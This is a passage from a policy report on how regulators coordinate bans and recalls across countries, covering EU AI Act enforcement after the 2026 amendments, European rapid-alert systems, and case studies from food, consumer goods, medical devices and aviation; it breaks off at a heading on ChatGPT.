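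Even then, the first country's order does not apply directly in other countries. Each country's authority issues its own order, and the Act requires only "appropriate" restrictions, so Poland might withdraw a system that France had limited to adults.

The authority must state the exact grounds for its order and normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond before issuing it. In an emergency it can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the order. An EU authority could therefore act as fast as the US government did against Fable 5, but it could not justify its order with an unexplained "national security threat".

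### What the 2026 amendments left for national authorities

Articles 79 to 81 have applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They greatly reduced what national authorities can use the three articles for, without changing the articles themselves.

The authority's notice must indicate whether the breach falls under any of four headings, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* lists in full:

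- a prohibited practice
- a high-risk system that fails the requirements for such systems
- a flaw in the technical standards that companies follow to meet the Act
- a breach of the transparency rules, such as the duty to label deepfakes

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until those dates, the prohibitions and the transparency rules are almost the only grounds for an order. A properly labelled hacking agent that avoids the prohibited practices might break neither, so an authority could have strong evidence of danger but no breach to act on.

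Two related articles do not fill this gap. The European Commission's *Article 82* covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. Springlex's *Article 80* covers systems that a company has wrongly classed as not high-risk. The amendments also postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, so neither article is likely to be much use before December 2027.

The same amendments added a ban that national authorities can already enforce. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A general image tool breaks the ban if such images are a foreseeable result and it lacks reasonable safeguards. The shorter 30-day period for objections applies to breaches. The ban would not cover many of the bikini pictures people made with Grok in January, because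 it applies only to images of exposed intimate parts or sexual activity.

A national authority could not use Article 79 against Grok. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office alone enforces the Act against systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and against systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. ChatGPT and Claude's own app appear to fall into the first category, and Grok on X into both. National authorities still enforce the Act in some excepted areas, including AI for critical infrastructure, policing, banks and courts. They also keep their powers under other laws, such as data protection law.

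An authority that suspects a problem with an AI system supervised by the AI Office can ask the Office to look into it. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. General-purpose models themselves come under a separate regime, which the Office also runs.

For example, if a start-up in Lyon sells an app that undresses people in photographs and builds it on someone else's model, France can ban the app, and the other countries must follow after 30 days unless somebody objects. If the same function appears in Grok, France can only send a request. Putting a central office in charge of the largest services makes sense, since 27 authorities could easily disagree about ChatGPT. But it leaves the EU's mutual recognition rule applying mostly to smaller products, which are less likely to cause an emergency in many countries at once.

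National authorities were also slow to start. Countries had to appoint them by August 2025, but in April 2026 the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed contact points for only eight of the 27 member states, three of them awaiting final adoption. A missing entry doesn't prove that a country had no authority. But Article 79 treats silence as agreement, so a country whose authority barely exists will be counted as agreeing.

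### Safety Gate and urgent EU-wide bans

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, in the version at EUR-Lex (2026), covers most consumer goods other than food. Its alerts reach other countries much faster than bans do under Article 79. An authority that acts against a product with a serious risk must report this within four working days through Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system. The Commission then has four working days to check the report and pass it on. Other authorities that act on the same product must also report this within four working days. In urgent cases, an authority can send an alert about a measure it is still planning.

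Other countries must presume that a product is dangerous once one authority has decided so, but the regulation sets no deadline for removing it. If two authorities investigate and disagree, the Commission can issue an opinion, which they must consider but don't have to follow. Safety Gate therefore warns countries quickly without guaranteeing a result, while the AI procedure takes months to produce a binding one. Authorities can use both for the same AI system, because Safety Gate also carries alerts under the general law on market surveillance.

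The regulation also lets the Commission ban, suspend or restrict a product throughout the EU if the product presents a serious risk, other EU procedures cannot deal with that risk in time, and only an EU-wide measure would work. When the danger is urgent, the ban can apply immediately. Under the EU's general rules for such measures, the Commission must then put the ban before a committee of national representatives within 14 days, and the ban ends if the committee votes against it.

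Every such measure must state when it will expire. By default, it also stops companies from exporting the product. This is the reverse of the order against Fable 5, which barred only foreigners.

Acting first, voting soon afterwards and setting an end date would suit an AI emergency much better than a three-month wait. However, the power covers only risks to consumers' health and safety, so it would be a poor fit for a model that helps criminals rob banks. Lawyers could also dispute whether a hosted chatbot is a product. The AI Act gives the Commission no similar power over the systems that national authorities supervise.

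### How many authorities should have to agree?

The first section's calculation for ten regulators also works for the EU. Suppose that a safe AI system is on sale in all 27 member states, that every authority investigates it, and that each has an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly condemning it. If any one order binds everyone, the chance of a wrongful general withdrawal is:

1 − 0.98²⁷ ≈ 42 per cent

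If two authorities must reach the same conclusion, a mistake by just one authority no longer affects the others. The probability of exactly one mistake is 27 × 0.02 × 0.98²⁶, or about 32 per cent. Subtracting this from the 42 per cent chance of at least one mistake leaves about a 10 per cent chance that everyone loses a safe system.

The same rule delays action against a dangerous system, and the length of the delay depends on how many authorities are actually working on it. The table again assumes that each takes five days on average, with exponentially distributed delays:

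| Orders needed to bind everyone | Safe system lost everywhere (27 investigate) | Average wait if dangerous (27 investigate) | Safe system lost everywhere (3 investigate) | Average wait if dangerous (3 investigate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 42% | 4 hours | 6% | 1.7 days |
| Two | 10% | 9 hours | 0.1% | 4.2 days |
| Three | 1.6% | 14 hours | Under 0.01% | 9.2 days |

If 27 authorities investigate, getting a second opinion takes about five hours and prevents most false alarms. The case for a second opinion is weaker if only three authorities have the staff to test a system, which is probably closer to reality for advanced AI. Getting one then takes two and a half days, and the risk of a false alarm is only 6 per cent without it.

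Suppose also that one in ten of the systems under investigation really is dangerous. With three authorities, waiting for a second opinion is worthwhile only if a wrongful withdrawal does more than about five times the harm a dangerous system does in a day. That might be true of a chatbot that gives bad medical advice to a few users, since many firms could depend on the chatbot, but it is very unlikely to be true of one that helps people make a biological weapon.

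As in the first section, these figures assume that the authorities judge independently, which the EU's rule on reusing evidence makes less likely. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a convincing but flawed report circulates among the 27 authorities, and that each then has a 50 per cent chance of condemning the safe system. The risk rises from 10 to about 15 per cent under the two-order rule, and from 1.6 to about 7 per cent under the three-order rule. Requiring a fourth or fifth order would barely help, because the flawed report would almost certainly persuade at least five authorities.

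It would help more to require the second authority to run its own test, using a different method if possible. Otherwise the second order may be no more independent than Italy's vaccine pause was.

Under Article 79, by contrast, one order is enough unless somebody objects. The value of this safeguard depends on how many authorities read the notices they receive. If each of the other 26 has only a 5 per cent chance of examining a mistaken order and objecting in time, the chance that nobody objects is 0.95²⁶, or 26 per cent. Combined with the 42 per cent chance of a mistaken order, this gives about an 11 per cent risk of losing a safe system everywhere. The two-order rule carries a similar risk but takes hours or days, while the objection period lasts at least a month.

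### Recognition outside the EU: the example of medicines

The EU can require its members to follow one another's decisions because they share a legislature and a court. Other countries don't share these institutions, and their medicines regulators mostly use a weaker practice called reliance. Under WHO's 2021 guidance, a regulator that relies on another gives significant weight to the other's assessment but remains responsible for its own decision. Since January 2024, for instance, the British medicines regulator has had a fast procedure for medicines already approved by the EU or by any of six countries, including the United States and Japan. It aims to decide within 60 days in simple cases and can still refuse approval.

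A regulator needs legal authority to act on a foreign finding. Without it, a court could cancel the regulator's order because the regulator had made no finding of its own. An AI law could name a few trusted foreign authorities and treat an order from any of them as sufficient grounds for a 14-day pause. The regulator would use those days to examine the evidence, and would need reasons of its own to extend the pause.

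Governments can cooperate more loosely without changing their laws. For example, *Good Practice for Market Surveillance* (2025), a handbook for European inspectors, is also meant for Swiss authorities in industries covered by an EU–Swiss recognition agreement. But a country must align its product laws with the EU's before it can become a full member of Safety Gate.

Regulators also need to see the evidence behind a foreign order. The General Product Safety Regulation lets the Commission exchange information with foreign authorities if they reciprocate, keep it confidential and use it only to protect consumers. The EMA and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have had a confidentiality arrangement since 2003. They still reached different conclusions about rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug sold as Avandia that some studies had linked to heart attacks. On 23 September 2010, the EMA recommended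 suspending it throughout the EU, while the FDA kept it on sale under tight restrictions. The FDA lifted most of these restrictions in 2013, after a new analysis of a large trial found no increase in heart attacks.

The case suggests that regulators with shared evidence can act on the same day but may not take the same action. Medicines regulators have decades of experience with standard clinical trials. AI regulators have no equally accepted tests, so they will probably disagree more often. They may find it easier to recognise one another's short pauses than permanent bans.

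Companies and users need somewhere to appeal. If Canada had copied the American order against Fable 5, a Canadian court could have ended the Canadian measure but not the American one. To judge whether Canada was right to copy the order, the court would have needed at least a summary of the evidence, and the Commerce Department's letter contained very little evidence. A recognition agreement should therefore require the country that acts first to provide a statement of reasons that foreign courts can read.

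A copied order also needs an expiry date, and it should end sooner if the first country lifts the original order. Under Safety Gate, authorities must already report when they change or withdraw a measure. A Canadian order linked to the US controls in this way would have ended when Washington lifted them on June 30. Without that link, Canadians would have had to wait for their own regulator to reconsider, much as users in Indonesia waited nine days longer for Grok than users in Malaysia did.

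## Why have dangerous products stayed on sale in some countries after others acted?

European authorities have exchanged urgent alerts about food and consumer goods for decades, but dangerous products have still stayed on sale in some countries for weeks or months after officials elsewhere knew about them. Four cases show where the delays occurred: an insecticide in eggs, a mould-killer in furniture, unapproved silicone in breast implants and a bacterial toxin in baby milk. The longest delays came before anyone sent an alert. Once sent, alerts usually reached other countries quickly, but those countries often drew different conclusions from them.

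| Product | Officials first know | Alert to other countries | First public ban or recall | Common action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs with fipronil | 26 October 2016 (Dutch tip); 2 June 2017 (Belgian test result) | 20 July 2017 | 22 July 2017 | 31 July 2017 |
| Furniture with dimethylfumarate | 2008 | Date unclear | 4 December 2008 | 1 May 2009 |
| PIP breast implants | Late 2009 | 30 March 2010 | 29 March 2010 | None on advice to patients |
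| Infant formula with cereulide | Late November 2025 | 10 December 2025 | 10 December 2025 | 2 February 2026 |

### Fipronil: nine months as a criminal case

Fipronil is an insecticide that EU law forbids on hens. Chickfriend, a Dutch cleaning company, used a product containing fipronil to kill mites in henhouses, but told farmers only about the eucalyptus and menthol oils in it. The Dutch food safety agency, the NVWA, got its first hint in October 2016, when a detective reported hearing fipronil mentioned on phone taps in an unrelated case. Two more tips followed in November. All three went to one detective in the agency's criminal branch, and the inspectors who normally handle food safety left the matter to that branch.

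In December, the criminal branch asked the agency's risk assessors whether the eggs were dangerous. The assessors sent the question back because it had not come through the right managers. The two sides met on 30 January 2017 and saw no acute danger, although nobody knew how much fipronil was reaching the eggs. The assessors left believing that the detectives would have samples tested. The detectives say they never agreed to that, and nobody kept minutes. Nobody tested the eggs, though testing a few dozen from treated farms would probably have shown whether they were dangerous.

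Belgium found the fipronil by luck, after an egg processor switched to a German laboratory that tested for more substances than its old one. The processor reported a high reading on 2 June. The Belgian food agency passed the case to its fraud unit and asked the NVWA whether it knew Chickfriend. On 28 June, an NVWA inspector replied that the NVWA's records held nothing against the company. The inspector's database did not include the files of the NVWA's own detectives, who had been collecting tips about Chickfriend for months.

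When eggs were found to be contaminated with fipronil in 2017, the EU had two channels for sharing information. The Rapid Alert System for Food and Feed (RASFF) alerts every member to a hazard, while the Administrative Assistance and Cooperation system lets a few authorities discuss suspected fraud in private. Belgium used the private channel on 6 July, and the European Commission heard nothing until Belgium issued a RASFF alert on 20 July, according to FoodNavigator's *Almost 600 fipronil alerts in RASFF* (2017). Belgium admitted that it had kept quiet since early June because of a fraud investigation, according to Medical Xpress' *What we know about Europe's tainted eggs scandal* (2017). EU law requires governments to report a threat to human health immediately, with no exception for fraud investigations.

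The Dutch government (2017) denied that the food safety authority, the NVWA, had known about fipronil in eggs in November 2016, because the tip it had received was about fipronil being used to clean henhouses. The agency had no proof that fipronil was in eggs, but one inspector recalls passing on a warning that it would reach them, and the risk assessors say they knew it could.

The nine-month delay probably made few people ill, though nobody could have known that in January. Out of hundreds of test results, only a few exceeded 0.72 milligrams per kilogram, the level above which officials could not exclude harm, according to the European Commission's *RASFF Annual Report 2017* (2018).

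After the alert, the response went too far. Germany published the codes of all eggs above the legal residue limit of 0.005 milligrams, while the Netherlands at first named only those above 0.06, its safe daily level for a child. A Dutch minister phoned his German counterpart to try to stop a public announcement, but failed. On 1 August, the NVWA's deputy head said on television that anyone who could do without eggs until Sunday should do so. Two days later, two big German supermarket chains removed all Dutch eggs, including those from farms that Chickfriend had never visited. DutchNews' *Contaminated eggs scandal* (2018) reports that farmers slaughtered 3.6 million hens during the scandal.

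The Commission and member states then agreed to join the two channels. Each country would have one contact point for both and would have to enter any case with a possible health risk into the shared system. Only sensitive evidence of fraud would stay in a restricted system. Belgium could similarly have warned its neighbours about the eggs in June without naming its suspects.

### Three national bans with three different scopes

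Dimethylfumarate stops mould growing on leather. Manufacturers outside Europe put pouches of it inside sofas and shoe boxes. The chemical evaporated, passed through clothing and caused painful rashes and burns. Hundreds of consumers suffered, according to the European Commission (2009).

France banned the sale of seats and footwear containing DMF in December 2008. Later that month Spain banned DMF in all consumer goods that touch the skin, and in January Belgium banned it in all products. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 March 2009* (2009) notes that no other member state had taken specific measures by then. It lists DMF injuries in France and in four countries that had no ban (Poland, Finland, Sweden and the United Kingdom), but none in Spain or Belgium.

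The evidence does not explain these differences. France and Belgium relied on the same study, in which patients reacted strongly to as little as 1 milligram of DMF per kilogram. Yet the French ban would not have covered soft toys, although officials found DMF in at least one.

The EU-wide ban set a limit of 0.1 milligrams, a tenth of the dose that had caused strong reactions, and ordered a recall from 1 May 2009, 148 days after the French decree. Part of the problem was that EU rules already prevented factories in Europe from treating goods with DMF but did not stop anyone importing goods treated elsewhere. A permanent restriction on chemicals would have taken too long, so the Commission adopted a one-year emergency ban. It was still extending that ban in January 2012, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 26 January 2012* (2012).

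### PIP: a fast warning after nine years of deception

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants that surgeons used in more than 65 countries, according to IOL. From 2001, it filled most of them with an unapproved silicone gel.

A single certificate allowed PIP to sell its breast implants throughout the European market. Under EU law at the time, a manufacturer chose a private certification body, which checked the design and audited the factory about once a year. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German company. National regulators could step in only after the implants were on sale. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that his staff hid the unapproved gel before the auditors' visits, which were announced in advance. In the United States, silicone implants needed approval from the regulator itself, and PIP's never received it.

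*Situation update on checking procedures performed by the health authorities* (2012), by the French health products agency Afssaps, describes how the fraud ended. The agency noticed an abnormal number of breast implant ruptures in late 2009. It inspected the factory from 16 to 18 March 2010, found the wrong gel and suspended the implants on 29 March. It told the British regulator, the MHRA, the next day, according to the MHRA's *Silicone gel filled breast implants* (2010). On 31 March, the MHRA told British surgeons to stop using the implants.

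The international alert took about a day, so an earlier inspection would have done far more good than a faster alert. An internal report by an employee of the French agency concluded that a quicker response could have spared up to 10,000 women the implants, as de Pracontal reported for the news site Mediapart. The agency denies hiding anything.

Regulators could easily stop new operations with PIP breast implants because surgeons had other implants available. They found it much harder to advise women who already had PIP implants. In December 2011, France said that surgeons should offer removal even without signs of a fault. On 6 January 2012, Germany's regulator recommended removal as a precaution. On the same day, the British government left the decision to each woman and her doctor, according to the Health Foundation's *PIP breast implant scandal*.

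The scientific findings hardly differed. The French cancer institute found no extra risk of cancer, and British experts found no significant evidence of danger to health, although the implants ruptured more often than other implants. Governments weighed these facts differently because removing the implants carried risks, and so did leaving them in until they ruptured. Either advice was defensible, but a woman who read both had reason to suspect that one of the governments was hiding something.

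### Infant formula: one ingredient and eight companies

Cereulide is a toxin that makes people vomit and that survives heating. In late November 2025, Nestlé's Dutch factory found it in infant formula that had not yet left the factory. The company traced it to arachidonic acid oil, a fatty ingredient from a Chinese producer. On 10 December, it recalled 25 batches in 15 European markets. ECDC and EFSA's *Multi-country foodborne event caused by cereulide in infant formula products* (2026), a joint report by the EU's disease and food safety agencies, gives the order in which countries then issued alerts:

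| Date | Country | Subject of the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December | Italy | Formula from the Dutch factory |
| 5 January | Austria | Formula from a German factory, which Austrian officials had sampled on 16 December |
| 8 January | Spain, Switzerland | Formula from factories in both countries; contaminated oil mixes from a Swiss supplier |
| 9 January | Italy | A second company's formula |
| 12 January | France | Formula from a French factory |
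| 22 January | Croatia | Formula from the Dutch factory, which Croatian officials had also sampled on 16 December |
| 23 January | Ireland | Another company's formula and base powder |
| 26 January | Germany | Products made with the Irish powder |

(The table leaves out further alerts from Switzerland and France.)

Eight companies had received the oil, most through different suppliers, so each new recall depended on someone tracing another branch of the supply chain. The Swiss supplier's later tests showed that the contamination dated back to October 2024.

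In *Infant formula alert exposes gaps in EU food safety oversight* (2026), Safe Food Advocacy Europe accuses the Dutch authorities of knowing about the toxin in December without telling other countries or the Commission. The chronology supports this only in part. It shows no Dutch alert, but Italy issued one on the day of the recall, and Nestlé itself had told the Commission. Other countries therefore knew about the recalled batches, but they seem to have learned about the oil only on 6 January, when the Commission explained it to the network. If they had known about the oil in December, they could have warned every other company that bought it.

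They also had no agreed limit for cereulide. The Commission had to ask EFSA for one while recalls were under way (Food Safety Magazine, 2026). After EFSA published its advice on 2 February, Nestlé's Dutch factory recalled batches that had passed its tests in December.

In January, the Commission asked China for details of the producer's other customers through an international network of food authorities, but it had received no answer by 13 February. By then, seven European countries had reported sick infants, most with mild symptoms. French authorities were investigating infant deaths but had found no link to the formula. In a letter that month, the campaign group foodwatch (2026) complained that the full sequence of events was still unclear.

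### How often authorities act on an alert

In 2017, RASFF members sent 942 alerts about serious risks in food already on the market and an average of 6.1 follow-up messages for each. Fipronil alone produced 719 follow-ups, and without it the average falls to about 5.3. These figures suggest an active network but don't show how many countries removed the food, because one country can send several follow-ups and many follow-ups only give details of where a product went.

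Other consumer goods, which Safety Gate covers, get less attention. In 2024, Safety Gate carried just over 4,100 alerts and just under 4,300 follow-ups, or about one follow-up per alert. This does not prove neglect, since many products reach only a few countries, and an authority that looks for a product and finds nothing may not report it. But an authority that issues an alert and hears nothing back cannot tell whether the others looked and found nothing or never looked.

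Recalled goods also return to sale online. In 2015, officials from OECD countries and some other countries searched online for 693 products that a government had banned or recalled, and found 68 per cent of them on sale. The officials chose which products to look for, so the share for all recalled goods may be lower.

False alarms seem to be rare. RASFF members withdrew 15 alerts (1.6 per cent) in 2017 after receiving new information, though this includes only the mistakes that somebody noticed. In a similar case, the Dominican Republic reported dangerous bacteria in Spanish infant formula. Neither Spain nor the US Food and Drug Administration found any in repeat tests, and Spain had the notice withdrawn.

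### A recall that two countries announced together

On 28 June 2016, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, Health Canada and IKEA jointly recalled chests of drawers that could tip over onto small children. The recall covered about 29 million chests in the United States and 6.6 million in Canada. Because both countries acted on the same day, shoppers in one could not buy a chest that had already been recalled in the other.

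This worked because the regulators agreed on the danger and the remedy before telling the public, and because a single company sold the same furniture in both countries and preferred one announcement to two. Since 2008, American law has also let the commission share confidential information with foreign agencies that promise to protect it, so Canadian officials did not have to wait for a press release.

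The agreement covered only North America. IKEA recalled chests in China two weeks later, after criticism there, but went on selling them in Europe, where it said they met local safety standards. The North American recall was also late and incomplete. Children had died in 2014, and IKEA had at first offered only free kits for fixing the chests to a wall. In 2017, a recalled chest killed a two-year-old in California whose parents had not heard of the recall.

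### Would a hosted AI model be easier to stop?

The need to trace a product would seldom delay action on a hosted model, since nobody would have to visit 180 farms or rely on parents to check the number on a tin. The other causes of delay would remain.

Uncertainty about severity might be worse for AI models, because a jailbreak has no legal limit as fipronil does. But any authority with access to the model can repeat a suspicious prompt the same afternoon, without samples or a laboratory. The Dutch officials' main mistake was not making anyone responsible for answering the question. An AI regulator could avoid this by naming one person to run the test and setting a deadline for the result.

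Warnings about AI could easily go to the wrong office, since a report might reach the police, a cybersecurity agency, a data protection authority or a trade ministry, depending on who notices the problem. A regulator that checks only its own files before answering a foreign colleague could repeat the NVWA's reply of 28 June. It should at least ask the police and the security services before saying that it knows of no problem.

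Secrecy would be harder to overcome with AI than it was in the fipronil egg scandal, since many AI incidents involve hacking, and intelligence agencies guard their sources more closely than food inspectors do. The reform that followed that scandal would still help, because a warning to other governments can usually leave out the suspects' names and the exact prompt.

Different thresholds would also cause trouble, as they did with eggs and formula, because people would see the same model banned in Germany and recommended in the Netherlands. To avoid this, regulators could agree on a provisional limit at the start and revise it when better evidence arrives, as long as they tell the public that it may change.

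Regulators would depend even more on an AI developer than they do on the manufacturer of a physical product. Relying on the manufacturer saved time in the infant formula case, because Nestlé found the toxin and reported it, but it let the breast implant maker PIP continue its fraud for nine years. An AI developer holds the usage records and can change its model overnight, so a dishonest one could show inspectors a safer version than the one its customers get. Regulators can reduce this risk by testing the model without notice through ordinary customer accounts. TÜV's auditors did not make unannounced inspections of PIP.

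### A model hidden inside other products

An AI model inside another company's product is much more like the contaminated oil. A hospital's booking system, a bank's help desk and a talking toy might all use the same model without their users knowing. Even the model's name may not identify it, because a software firm can easily adapt a model and rename it, much as the Dutch company Rofil sold PIP's implants as its own "M-Implants".

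If all three products reach the model through its developer's computers, the developer can stop them at once. If the software firms have downloaded the weights, somebody must warn each firm, and the warning may have to pass through several companies. In the formula case, oil went from the Chinese producer to a German supplier, then to a Dutch manufacturer of oil mixes, and then to an Italian formula company. Suppose a warning has a 90 per cent chance of getting through each of those three links. The last company then has a 0.9³, or 73 per cent, chance of receiving it. Of 100 companies at the end of such chains, about 27 would keep selling the product without knowing of the danger.

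A regulator with a list of which products contain which models could avoid most of this by writing to all 100 directly. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to the companies that build on those models. In an emergency, the regulator needs information from those companies about which models their products contain.

Even with such a list, the right measure would differ from product to product. Cereulide is harmful in any baby's bottle, but a model that gives wrong drug doses is dangerous in a hospital and probably harmless in a bank's help desk. Ordering every company to remove the model would hurt those using it safely, as German supermarkets hurt Dutch farmers whose eggs were clean. Regulators could instead send everyone the same warning, stop the medical uses immediately and give the other companies a few days to show that the fault does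 not affect them.

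## Does it work to let one authority lead for all?

Aviation regulators have for decades let one national authority lead for the others, and European data protection regulators have done so since 2018. Both systems work well when the lead authority acts promptly, but other countries eventually stop following if it hesitates. This took a day with the Boeing 737 MAX and months with Meta's advertising.

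### Trusting the leader

Following a lead authority saves a great deal of work. A country whose airlines fly thirty Boeing aircraft does not need engineers who can check Boeing's flight software, and Boeing does not have to explain the software to 190 governments. But the countries that follow accept the risk that the lead authority may be wrong, slow or too close to the company.

A leader's assurance that a product is safe is useful only if the leader is less likely to give it for a dangerous product. Suppose a host state sees a 30 per cent chance that a product is dangerous, and would ban it at anything above 10 per cent. If the leader clears 95 per cent of safe products and only 5 per cent of dangerous ones, its clearance of this product lowers the chance of danger to 2 per cent, and the host state should follow the leader. If the leader still clears 95 per cent of safe products but clears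 half of the dangerous ones, the chance falls only to 18 per cent, and the host state should ban the product.

### How aviation regulators divide the work

The rules come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. The "State of Design" is the country with authority over the company that designed the aircraft. It holds the main technical knowledge and must send other countries the information they need to keep the aircraft safe, according to *ICAO Annex 8 State Responsibilities Related to Design & Production*, from the training company Sofema Online. Much of this information comes as airworthiness directives, which are orders to inspect an aircraft, modify it or change how pilots fly it. For Boeing, the State of Design is the United States, whose regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

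The country where an aircraft is registered makes the final decision, according to ICAO (2011). That country can adopt an American directive or make its own assessment, and any country can close its airspace to a foreign aircraft. The FAA leads because other regulators trust its expertise, and they can stop following it overnight without breaking a treaty.

### Three days in March 2019

On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. A program called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high. The FAA ordered changes to the flight manual, and regulators elsewhere largely relied on that remedy while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, another MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157.

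| Date in March 2019 | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashes |
| 11 | China bans the aircraft; the FAA tells other regulators how work on the fixes is going |
| 12 | Australia, Singapore, Britain, France, Germany and others suspend flights; Ireland follows at 15:00, and the EU's aviation agency, EASA, suspends flights across Europe from 19:00 UTC |
| 12 | The FAA repeats that the aircraft is safe |
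| 13 | Canada grounds it, and the United States follows later the same day |

Channels TV's *Key dates in the Boeing 737 MAX crisis* (2019) reports that American officials at first saw "no basis" for grounding the plane. Canada delayed almost as long. Its transport minister, Marc Garneau, had said he would not hesitate to board a MAX, but changed his mind on 13 March when new data arrived, according to Travelweek's *Boeing and the worldwide grounding of the 737 Max*. Axios' *Everything you need to know about the Boeing 737 MAX crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA also cited new evidence from the Ethiopian crash.

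A European directive normally names the foreign directive it follows. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2019-0051R1* (2019) lists "None" because US regulators had not issued one. EASA said it acted because it could not rule out that similar causes had contributed to both crashes. A second order, EASA's *Safety Directive 2019-01* (2019), dealt with airlines from outside the EU.

Even within Europe, countries did not wait for EASA, the body that was supposed to act for them. The Irish Aviation Authority's *IAA Statement* (2019) shows that Ireland used a 1993 national law to suspend flights four hours before EASA's measure took effect. The four hours made little difference, but the decision shows how quickly countries can stop deferring to a shared authority once people have died.

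Almost every country grounded the MAX quickly, within about three days of the crash. The rules were inconsistent for two of those days, when an airline could fly the aircraft in Chicago but not in Shanghai.

### Why the FAA waited

The host states had no better evidence than the FAA. Both sides knew that two new aircraft of the same type had crashed soon after take-off within five months. The FAA wanted data before it would ground the aircraft, while China and EASA wanted it grounded until they had data.

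The US Transportation Department's inspector general later examined the FAA's emails from those days, which supported officials' account that they had wanted more detailed data, according to AVweb. The FAA had received preliminary flight data on 11 March but had trouble interpreting it. CNN (2023) reported that the inspector general concluded the FAA's delay "aligned with its typical processes" but called those processes outdated. This suggests that the FAA's assurance on 12 March was weak evidence of safety, because the agency would have said the same about a dangerous aircraft until the data arrived. It does not suggest that the FAA was protecting Boeing.

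Engineers in the FAA's Seattle office disagreed with the wait and recommended grounding the Boeing Max. On 12 March, one of them drafted a preliminary estimate that the risk was more than 13 times the FAA's guideline. An official said this implied a 25 per cent chance of another accident within 60 days, according to MarketBeat's *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023). No foreign regulator appears to have seen the estimate.

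If the engineer was right, the chance of a crash was about 0.5 per cent a day, so grounding the aircraft two days sooner would have avoided a risk of about 1 per cent. The 132 days between the two crashes carried far more risk. An FAA analysis from December 2018 estimated that the MAX might have about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix to MCAS. The agency judged that new instructions to pilots would be enough in the meantime. Other countries accepted this judgement, and that was the most harmful failure of the lead authority model in this case.

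### A leader that did not know the design

Followers rely on the leader mainly because it has examined the product. The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also criticised the FAA's supervision of the Boeing employees who do much of the certification work on the agency's behalf. A foreign regulator that accepted the American certificate was therefore relying partly on Boeing's own opinion of its aircraft.

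The FAA responded by setting up a group to review the original certification, with experts from nine foreign authorities, including those of China, Indonesia and the EU. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) describes a second group, in which regulators from the US, Brazil, Canada and the EU jointly tested the new pilot training.

However, the Senate Commerce Committee found that during work on the repaired aircraft, Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. That gave other countries good reason to check the results themselves.

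### One aircraft, many return dates

The FAA lifted its order on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. Other countries made their own decisions:

| Authority | Flights allowed again | Days after the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 25 November 2020 | 7 |
| Canada | 20 January 2021 | 63 |
| EU | 27 January 2021 | 70 |
| Australia | 26 February 2021 | 100 |
| India | 26 August 2021 | 281 |
| China | 2 December 2021 | 379 |

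Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023.

Canada and EASA used some of the extra time to improve safety. They ran their own test flights. Both let pilots switch off a distracting stall warning when it was plainly false, which the FAA had not allowed. EASA also temporarily barred the MAX from some high-precision landings.

China's delay is harder to explain on safety grounds, since the aircraft had been flying elsewhere for a year without a similar accident. China had been the first to act on a real danger, but it was among the last to accept that engineers had fixed it. Relations between Beijing and Washington were poor, and China was developing a rival airliner. None of this proves a political motive, but it shows that a follower can have interests too.

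Working together on the training review may have helped the others to agree. Its three partners, Brazil, Canada and the EU, returned sooner than the other followers in the table. But Mexico, which took no part in the review, also moved within weeks.

Other regulators did later follow the FAA again. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA grounded the affected aircraft the next day, and EASA adopted its order at once, although it knew of no European airline with aircraft in that configuration. The FAA did not obviously know Boeing much better than before. That October, the Department of Transportation OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found those processes ineffective. Other regulators seem more willing to overlook a leader's weaknesses when it acts within a day.

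### The one-stop-shop in EU data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, makes the lead authority model binding. It applies in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. If a company handles the data of people in several of these countries, the regulator where it has its main European office leads the case, an arrangement lawyers call the one-stop-shop. For Meta, X and many other American companies, that regulator is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC).

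The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned, who have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the national regulators sit, settles the dispute with a binding decision.

Article 66 lets a regulator that sees an urgent need to protect people bypass the lead authority, but only in its own country and for at most three months (EDPB, 2023). It must immediately give the other regulators its reasons. If it thinks a lasting measure is also urgently needed, it can ask the Board for a binding decision, which the Board must make by simple majority within two weeks of the file being complete.

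Article 66 therefore limits the damage from both delay and overreaction. A regulator does not have to wait for a slow lead authority, but it can act only in its own country until a majority agrees with it.

### ChatGPT: no leader, then a late one

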